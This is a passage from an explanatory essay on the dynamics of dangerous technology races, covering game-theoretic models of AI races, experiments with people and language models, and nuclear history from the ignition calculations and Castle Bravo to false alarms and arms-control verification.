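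More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a state's chances of winning. In one example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that letting states know each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous when decisiveness (*q*) is above about 6, and safer when it is below that. Two evenly matched states have a much stronger reason to cut corners if a tiny advantage settles the race than if the outcome is still largely a matter of luck. The warning about openness therefore seems most relevant late in a race, when everyone knows what has to be built.

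Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the amount of uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates were good enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take, and it greatly increased its spending. This fits their theory, but the outbreak of war would also explain it, and more simply. They also cite the missile gap as a case where poor information made a race worse, since the United States was racing to catch up with a largely imaginary Soviet lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it well.

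The outlook is worse if the model is changed so that the loser can also cause a disaster, as can happen in real races because they often involve a series of dangerous tests. Each state's precautions then remove only part of the risk but still slow it down by the same amount. If enmity is 1, neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, both states choose half the safety level they would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered.

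The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the possibility of waiting. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it. They can use the most powerful version they know how to build or a weaker one they understand better. A state that learns enough masters the technology and can then use it without risk of disaster.

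In this model, a close race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader. A capable laggard that badly wants to stop its rival may gamble on an early deployment, and catching up makes it more careful because it no longer needs the gamble to have a good chance of winning. But if enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little hope of winning, it tends to wait, and the danger grows if it catches up. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a laggard whose rival knows its capability never wins, so a large lead always makes the race safer.

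Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology modestly safer can increase the overall danger and leave everybody worse off. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version available to a state has a 22% chance of causing a disaster when deployed, both states avoid using it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4%. If safety research reduces the 22% to 16%, both states deploy the powerful version immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Further safety improvements reduce the risk again.

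That does not make safety research a bad idea in general, since the result depends on states being close to changing their minds. But people judging a safety improvement have to ask whether it makes deployment more likely, as well as whether it makes a given deployment less dangerous.

The models differ on openness and on whether close races are dangerous, but greater enmity never makes the race safer in any of them. One way to use this result is to offer the laggard something in return for holding back. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that rivals can sometimes avoid a race through a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. The pact can be self-enforcing, meaning each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it.

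### When the winner would die too

Since the disaster in these models also hits whoever causes it, a sufficiently terrible disaster might seem enough to stop the race. Tan argues that it may make no difference. In his two-player model, the first to deploy the AI could win a prize *V*. Deployment costs *I* and has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, which would cost each player *L*. The player who deploys first expects

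(1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *L* − *I*.

The other actor gets none of the prize but still suffers any catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −*p* × *L*. The advantage of going first is the difference between the two expected payoffs, (1 − *p*) × *V* − *I*, in which *L* cancels out because both actors suffer the catastrophe whoever goes first.

Suppose *V* is 100, *I* is 10, *p* is 50% and *L* is 200. The first player expects to lose 60 and the other expects to lose 100, so each would rather go first. A player alone would refuse, because it would lose nothing by doing nothing. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 20 to 220. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the region would run from 20 to 2,020.

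The calculation assumes if one player holds back, the other will deploy anyway at the same risk. If holding back meant nobody deployed, both players would avoid an expected loss, and a worse catastrophe would give them a stronger reason to wait. Tan makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

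Tan also discusses a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan says the results differ because their players can still decide whether to race, while his are already racing. This explanation is reasonable, but it means his result cannot show that a real race can no longer be stopped. Whether it can be stopped depends on what each side would do if the other stopped, and on whether either side could find out.

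In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose how careful to be, and the prospect of a worse disaster does make them somewhat more careful. Enmity, *e*, is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster. If disasters become ten times worse and nothing else changes, an *e* of 1 falls to 0.1. With two teams that know each other's capabilities and *m* = 1, the chance of disaster then falls from 67% to about 10%. But the expected loss still rises by about 45%, because the damage grows by a factor of ten while the chance falls by a factor of less than seven.

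Even Tan's players would not deploy if catastrophe were nearly certain, because a winner who died could not collect the prize. In the example, if *p* were above 90%, the expected prize would not cover the cost of deployment. This is the strongest argument that a race could end by itself. But it requires the players to agree that the danger is that high, and the one with the lowest estimate may still go ahead, as under the unilateralist's curse.

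Each player may also think it would be more careful than its rival, though they cannot both be right. This belief adds an incentive to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals *L* multiplied by the rival's risk minus the player's own. If a player puts its own risk at 50% and its rival's at 60%, a catastrophic loss of 200 adds 20 to the advantage of going first, and a loss of 2,000 adds 200. The people most worried about a catastrophe could therefore be in the greatest hurry.

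Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it changed what the players stood to gain or lose. He suggests sharing the prize. If the loser were guaranteed half, neither player would gain by deploying first, and each could wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself. Sharing has much the same effect as reducing enmity in the other models, but it is unclear why a winner with total dominance would keep its promise to share.

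### Testing people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment and 338 were included in the main analysis. Each participant ran an imaginary company that competed against one other company.

In every round, both participants chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in each round:

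| Own choice | Payoff if the rival chose safe | Payoff if the rival chose unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied companies split it. A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

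Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks, which they measured separately, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was somewhat more common in the 10% group, which they added later, than in the other two. (One figure caption has this the wrong way round, but the tables agree on the direction.)

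Raising the risk from 60% to 90% may have made so little difference partly because the payoffs made getting slightly ahead very attractive in both groups. Against a rival that always plays safe, one unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, that one round carries a setback risk of about 7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group. A player who takes it can expect about 103 in the first group and 99 in the second, compared with 59 if both companies always play safe.

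Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds by about 80% for a player who had chosen safe development in the previous round and was at an average position in the race.

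The evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each further step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development while their opponent played safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, and those further ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again. In the type of analysis Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, the effects of position and of the opponent's last move both narrowly missed significance. It seems plausible that falling behind increases risk-taking, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

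Laboratory games are useful because researchers can control the payoffs and see every choice, which they cannot do with rival governments or companies. This experiment shows that many people will take risks to win a prize even when a setback would make them lose everything they have earned. It can't show that racing made them less careful than they would have been alone, because everyone had a rival. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, so people had a reason to choose it apart from winning. A setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone. The results are also weak evidence about large organisations, which have regulators, reputations and time to negotiate.

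Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* with AI language models as the players, and added versions for three to five companies. They tested seven models and found no common strategy. Models that chose unsafe development about equally often could respond quite differently to an opponent's moves or to their own position in the race. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as the number of companies grew from three to five.

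Pham and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the game, and the results are a reason to be cautious about such simulations. A model could recite the rules correctly and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Giving it the correct arithmetic could change its later choices, and so could relabelling the two options without changing the rules. Because every move affects the position in the next round, one mistake can alter the rest of the race even when each move looks sensible on its own.

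## Nuclear decisions that single states took for everyone

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of individual governments making decisions for everyone. A few officials and scientists made most of these decisions in secret, and several of the decisions were based on beliefs about physics or a rival that turned out to be false.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, led a small group of physicists studying bomb design. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than any previous event on Earth. At very high temperatures, light atomic nuclei fuse and release more heat. Teller wondered whether a bomb might start a fusion reaction that would spread around the world through the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea.

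Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, that a runaway reaction might be possible. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that such a reaction was impossible, but work on the bomb continued while they were being done. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had no choice, because German scientists might be building a bomb too.

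Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The gain would come mainly from nitrogen nuclei fusing with one another. The main loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, assuming, for example, that at high energies any two nuclei that touched would fuse.

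Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter and reached a low of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could produce such temperatures. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains, quoting the report, that the bombs would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and that in so much hot air the electrons would lose further energy to light.

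Konopinski and his colleagues still could not exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn, and they called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Later work supported their conclusion. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require both a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with twenty times its actual concentration of deuterium (heavy hydrogen).

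The best-known figure for the risk comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. After interviewing Compton, she reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. (Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as one in three million.) Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any calculation could have produced Buck's figure. LA-602 contains no probability estimate and nothing from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary in 2000 that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high.

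But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article. Kent infers that he did say it, and that he regarded a three-in-a-million risk as about the most that the war effort could justify. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, more than nine-tenths of them outside the United States, without counting future generations. One official was setting a limit on the risk on behalf of everyone alive, whether or not the number meant anything.

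Ord's criticism is about how the physicists checked their work. Secrecy ruled out any external review, and they had a strong motive to find that the bomb was safe to test. He suggests that a second team could have tackled the problem independently, and that a "red team" could have looked for the best arguments against going ahead. This matters because a calculation showing that a disaster is impossible is only as reliable as the people who did it. If there is a 1% chance that such a calculation contains a serious mistake, and a mistake would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the overall risk is 1 in 100,000. That is more than three times Compton's supposed limit. (Both inputs are invented.)

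Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not promise him that a nuclear reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler was plainly unhappy at the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star. If a runaway reaction had been possible, American caution would not have protected anyone from a German test.

### Castle Bravo

Ord doubts the ignition calculation partly because of a mistake that weapons scientists made twelve years later. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded an experimental hydrogen bomb, Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. The yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Planners had expected 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), or 5,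 according to Ord.

The fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. According to Ord, the designers expected only the lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion, but the lithium-7 released even more energy. The National Security Archive notes that the exact reasons for the miscalculation remain classified.

Bravo is only partly comparable to the ignition problem. Predicting its yield required getting every important reaction right, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues needed only an upper limit and could exaggerate the danger to be safe. But Bravo shows that an experienced team of experts can leave out a reaction altogether, which is the kind of mistake LA-602 allowed for on its last page.

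The unexpected yield was not the main reason people were hurt. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, found that the designers had calculated an upper limit of 15 megatons and sent it to the test's scientific leaders eleven days beforehand. Even at the expected yield, the cloud would have been large enough to drop fallout on inhabited atolls. The scientists put the device on a reef because they needed elaborate measuring equipment around it, and the explosion threw up pulverised coral that soon fell back as radioactive dust.

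Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed the wind, and *The Bravo Accident* repeats his explanation. Kunkle and Ristvet reject it because the winds differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, well within the normal error. The weather was somewhat better on each of the two previous days, and the device was ready, but the task force had orders not to fire before 1 March. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for the weapons establishment, which might be a reason to distrust them, but their account removes the two best excuses for what happened. The officials in charge risked other people's safety, and the risk would have existed even without any surprise in the physics.

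By Kunkle and Ristvet's count, about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The National Security Archive says that the authorities evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen. The fallout also hit 23 Japanese fishermen on a boat 14 miles outside the official danger area. The navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. One of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of liver ailments that the radiation may have aggravated. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American testing might account for up to 55% of all cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

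Compensation was slow and small. The American government gave Kuboyama's widow about $2,800 and paid Japan $2 million in 1955, but the victims in the Marshall Islands got nothing until the mid-1960s. The islanders had petitioned the United Nations within two months of the explosion, asking for an end to the tests or at least for all possible precautions. Officials in Washington conceded that the requests were "eminently reasonable" but replied that testing served general peace and security. When India's prime minister called for a halt to all tests, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the Soviet Union could cheat and catch up. The people harmed could not make either government weigh that harm against the value of staying ahead.

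### The feared German bomb

Many physicists had started work on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had fled the Nazis and were working in Britain, argued in 1940 that no shelter could protect people from a German bomb and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar weapon. Frisch later explained that the idea of such a bomb was fairly obvious, so some German scientists had probably had it too.

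German scientists discovered fission in December 1938, and Ord notes that by April 1942 their experimental reactor was producing more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. But in June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a full-scale bomb programme because they expected it to take too long to affect the war and to use labour and materials they needed elsewhere. An accident then destroyed the reactor, and Germany never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

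In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit that followed the advancing Allied armies, captured the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted further confirmation, and most of the scientists at Los Alamos did not hear of Goudsmit's conclusion.

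Joseph Rotblat heard from the head of the British team that Germany had given up its bomb project. He left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 and is usually described as the only scientist to quit it for reasons of conscience. He later wrote that when he asked colleagues why they stayed, they most often cited scientific curiosity. Others hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. By his account, General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had said at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

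Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into the bomb, said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Ord thinks that racing to build the bomb was reasonable given what people knew. He points out that Germany could have afforded one, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. That seems a good defence of the decision to start, but it doesn't explain why work continued at full speed after the end of 1944. By then the factories were built, most of the money had been spent and the project had acquired other purposes.

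It also set off the next arms race. *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts that after the Potsdam Conference of July and August 1945, Stalin ordered a rapid expansion of the Soviet programme, which had been a low priority since the German invasion. Soviet spies at Los Alamos saved his scientists a great deal of time, so a project meant to prevent a German monopoly helped to arm a different rival.

### The missile gap

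American analysts twice overestimated Soviet forces in the 1950s. In the middle of the decade, they believed the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik's launch, the Gaither committee warned President Eisenhower that Soviet intercontinental missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, who was working on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, recalled secret forecasts of several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade.

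| Soviet weapon | American forecast | Actual Soviet number | American number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers, mid-1950s | Hundreds | About 30 of the feared M-4 type in 1956 | Over 2,500 bombers of all types |
| Intercontinental missiles, 1961 | Several hundred | 4, according to Ellsberg | About 40 |

Satellite photographs largely settled the question of how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In September 1961 a new American intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers. Ellsberg later gave the true number as four, all at one site. He thought such a small force was hard to reconcile with the belief that Soviet leaders were bent on world conquest, because they had let pass the only period in which a crash programme might have given them the ability to disarm the United States.

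The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was partly to blame for the mistake. Hoping to make a weak force look strong, he had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He helped to provoke an American build-up that left him further behind. The build-up continued even after the truth emerged, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of those years, said that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

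Overestimating a dangerous enemy would be the safer mistake if the only risk were falling behind. But the extra weapons also gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more, which it did on a huge scale later in the 1960s.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

Between these episodes, the United States had a chance to hold back. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials expected. Teller and others called for a crash programme to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that might be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The Atomic Energy Commission sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer.

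The eight members who met that October thought an all-out effort to build the Super had a better than even chance of success within five years, and all eight advised against it. They disagreed about whether the United States should give up the weapon unconditionally. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, recommended never building it. They thought so large a bomb had no military use except to destroy whole populations, and feared it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the United States would have enough atomic bombs to retaliate. They also argued that refusing to build it could set an example that might put some limit on war.

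The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, condemned the weapon just as strongly, calling it "an evil thing considered in any light." But they wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop one. They thought such a pledge might work even without inspectors, because nobody could perfect a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and other countries could detect the tests.

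The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. President Truman agreed. On 31 January 1950 he met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked to study the question. He asked whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb, was told it could, and said there was no choice but to go ahead. He never proposed to Moscow a pledge not to build it. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, an author's summary of a paper on the history of the bomb, attributes this partly to disagreement at the time over whether nuclear weapons threatened humanity as a whole. Truman was only half persuaded that they did.

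Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a leading dissident, gave the most direct testimony on whether Stalin would have held back if Truman had. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the nuclear programme, already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He believed they would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity.

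The timing supports Sakharov's judgement. Soviet physicists were studying hydrogen bombs by 1946, and he joined the work in 1948, well before Truman's decision. But the Soviet government ordered full development only in February 1950, a few weeks after Truman's announcement. Sakharov was also a junior scientist and could only infer how Stalin would have reacted to an offer that nobody made. He was probably right about Stalin, but Stalin died in March 1953, before either side had a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could deliver.

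Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore laboratory, argued that it mattered less than it seemed whether Stalin would have matched American restraint, because the United States could have waited for evidence of a Soviet test and then caught up in time. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device, Mike, in November 1952, with a yield of about 10 megatons. The Soviet Union tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and did not test one comparable in design to Mike until November 1955. While it waited, the United States would have had plenty of ordinary atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton model that it tested two weeks after Mike.

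If York was right, restraint would have been safe even against a rival who took advantage of it, which was the condition Jervis considered decisive. But York had the benefit of hindsight. Truman's advisers had just been badly wrong about the Soviet atomic bomb, and they had no good way of knowing how far Soviet work on the Super had got. The case shows how much a government might gain from knowing that it has time to wait, but we can't tell whether waiting would have worked, because Truman did not wait.

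### False alarms

By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had built more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. The main danger now came from their plans for using these weapons, rather than from any single test or weapon. A missile could fly from one country to the other in about half an hour, and one fired from a submarine near the coast would arrive much sooner. Each side feared losing its forces or its leaders in a surprise attack, so each made plans that would let it launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles landed. These plans relied on computers and satellites to distinguish a real attack from a fault.

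On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. After about six minutes, officers established that satellites and radars had detected nothing. A simulated attack used for testing had entered the live warning system. Within days the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who had no control over the American software, wrote to President Carter to complain of the danger.

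On 3 June 1980 American screens again showed missiles, first two and then 220, and the numbers on different screens did not match. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause this time was a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents. The warning system tested its lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. The system had no routine check to catch such errors. The fault appeared again three days later.

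The Soviet early-warning system failed on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing everyone on board. Its new satellites reported one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

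In each of these incidents, people checked the warning against other evidence, and nobody came close to ordering a launch. But the checks worked partly because the false attacks looked odd. The reported numbers kept changing in 1980, and the attack reported in 1983 was implausibly small. The alarms also came when neither leader had immediate reason to expect an attack, although relations were very bad in 1983. The same false alarms might have been much harder to dismiss during a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

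Engineers could repair each fault once they had found it, and the Americans moved their testing to a separate site after 1979. But each side could repair only its own system, so a country with a perfect system would still be exposed to the other's mistakes. It also could not count on the risk from the other side staying the same, because that side's readiness to launch depended on how vulnerable it felt. In late 1983 the United States began to deploy accurate missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. They were meant to counter Soviet missiles aimed at Europe, but they left Soviet commanders even less time to decide whether a warning was real.

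### The case for deterrence

Defenders of nuclear deterrence reply that this account leaves out the main benefit. The great powers fought two enormous wars in the first half of the twentieth century and have fought nothing comparable since 1945. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz attributed this to nuclear weapons. He argued that leaders in earlier centuries could start a war hoping to win with bearable losses, but no sane leader can hope for that against a nuclear power able to strike back. On this view, preventing such wars may justify accepting a small chance of an accidental one.

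The argument that nuclear deterrence saves lives is a serious one, but it depends on nuclear war being very unlikely. As a rough calculation, suppose that without nuclear weapons a great-power war would kill 50 million people every 50 years, an average of a million a year, and that deterrence prevents all such wars. If a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people, the weapons save lives on balance only if the chance of nuclear war stays below 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) per year. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Even at one in three, that crisis alone would have added an average of about 0.4% per year over eight decades, eight times the limit. His figure was only an impression, though, and a war in 1962 would probably have killed fewer people than one in the 1980s, when the arsenals were much larger.

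It is also unclear how much nuclear weapons contributed to the peace. The political scientist John Mueller thinks that the memory of the Second World War, and general satisfaction with the settlement that followed it, would have been enough to keep the peace without them. Long gaps between very large wars are not unusual. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, calculated in 2018 that the peace would have to last another century or more before anyone could confidently distinguish it from an ordinary lull. The peace has also been incomplete, since American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea, where Soviet pilots secretly took part.

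Countries without nuclear weapons also benefit from deterrence, because they too were spared a third world war. But they also share the danger. Ord notes that smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests, so a nuclear war might starve people in countries that had no part in it. Waltz's argument also justifies much smaller arsenals than the two governments built. He held that a fairly small force is enough to deter an attack if the enemy cannot destroy it first, and a government that is sure its weapons would survive has no need to launch them on a satellite warning alone.

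## What inspection changed: nuclear treaties and the biological weapons ban

In 1950 Truman did not know how far the Soviet Union had got with the hydrogen bomb, and a decade later the United States was arming itself against Soviet missiles that mostly did not exist. A reliable way to see what the other side was doing might have made restraint less risky in both cases. Diplomats use the term "verification" for any method by which one party can check that another is keeping an agreement. Most of the important nuclear treaties since 1963 have relied on it. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale.

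### When cheating pays

Suppose a government would gain *G* by secretly breaking an agreement. The other parties have a chance *d* of detecting the violation, and if they do, they impose a penalty *P*. A government that looks only to its own interest cheats if

*G* > *d* × *P*.

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, the chance of detection has to exceed 20% to deter it. Inspection can therefore work without being anywhere near perfect. A single visit with a 5% chance of finding the violation is not enough, but five independent visits have a combined chance of about 23%. (If all five would miss the same hidden building for the same reason, the last four add nothing.)

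Weak penalties can cancel out good detection. If other governments punish only half of the violations they find, the expected penalty falls to 25 and the required chance of detection rises to 40%. If the penalty is below 10, cheating is worthwhile even if detection is certain. A government that suspects its rival of cheating might also value the forbidden weapon at 40 instead of 10. Deterring it would then take a detection rate above 80%, even if every detected violation were punished.

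A government that keeps an arms agreement also needs to learn of another party's violation early enough to respond. Herbert York's argument for delaying the hydrogen bomb depended on such a warning.

### Inspection first or disarmament first

The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the plans that followed. The most detailed was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. They assumed that inspecting national programmes would not be enough, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant with military uses, while countries kept their civilian reactors. That would have made detection simpler, because any national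 plant producing bomb material would have been a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

The authority would have spread its plants among several countries so that none gained a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The plan relied on "denatured" reactor fuel that nobody could turn into a weapon, but no such fuel is possible. It also depended on American and Soviet cooperation. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan was meant to be enforced through openness rather than immediate punishment.

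Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, made the plan much tougher. On 14 June he told the other delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different proposal.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of nuclear resources, including those of the Soviet Union | A ban on atomic weapons |
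| American bombs | Given up in stages, after controls were working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violations | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack | Penalties set by each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The main problem was the order of the steps. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have quit partway through after giving up very little. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could reliably tell whether the Soviet Union was building any.

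Earlier American plans had tried to solve this by dividing the process into stages, but the two sides' concessions were hard to match. The United States would still know how to make bombs after destroying the ones it had, while the Soviet Union could not take back what foreigners had learned about the location of its mines and factories. Soviet planners had to assume that a survey of these sites would also serve as a list of targets.

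Baruch argued most about the veto, which probably mattered less. A veto could have stopped the Security Council from voting to punish a violator, but, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was the threat of war, which no voting rule could provide or remove.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively killed it. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for it to fail. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. A better sequence of steps would probably not have saved the plan. But Zaidi and Dafoe admit that they had far less historical work on Soviet decisions to draw on, and that this is a single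 case whose outcome one large shock might have changed. Both countries kept developing bombs throughout the talks. The world had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### A ban that outsiders could check

The first major success came when governments stopped insisting on the inspections that the Baruch Plan had required. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had hoped to ban underground tests too, but could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Americans wanted about seven visits a year to places where seismometers had picked up suspicious tremors, and the Soviet government would accept no more than three.

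Governments could check the rest of the ban without visits. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris across borders, and an American aircraft had collected some after the first Soviet test in 1949. The sound of an underwater explosion travels a long way through the sea, and the United States launched satellites in October 1963 to look for explosions in space. A forbidden test was therefore likely to be detected, and a government had little to gain from one because it could learn most of what it wanted by testing underground.

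That is also why the treaty did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more than half of all their nuclear tests after signing it. It did reduce fallout, which had harmed bystanders in 1954, including the Marshall Islanders and the Japanese fishermen. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

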